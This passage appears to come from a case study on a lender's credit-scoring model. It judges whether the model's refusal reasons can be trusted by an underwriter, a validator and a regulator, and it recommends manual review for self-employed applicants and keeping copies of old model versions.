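| Underwriter | Can he tell whether to trust the 14%? | His screen doesn't show that only 40 of the 60,000 borrowers in the training data were self-employed | Fail |
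| Validator | Are the reasons faithful and stable? | The same three reasons appear in 19 of 20 repeat calculations, and correcting them lowers the risk to 7% | Pass |
| Regulator | Can the lender show in September how it reached the reasons? | The vendor replaced the model in June and kept no copy, and the lender saved only the score and the notice | Fail |

The notice seems good, because the applicant can dispute a missed payment she doesn't recognise and the validator has evidence that the reasons are the right ones. But the underwriter upheld a refusal based on an estimate that may mean little for someone like her. The lender should reopen her application and ask for her tax returns or a year of bank statements, which give better evidence of a self-employed person's income than the model can. It should also send other self-employed applicants to an underwriter until the vendor shows that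 the model works for them.

The lender can't repair the last failure for this applicant. If it recalculates her reasons with the new model, missed payments might come first on the list, and nobody could tell whether the difference came from an error in the March notice or from the change of model. The lender can only prevent the problem in future decisions, by requiring the vendor to keep old versions of the model and by saving each factor's contribution on the day of the decision.
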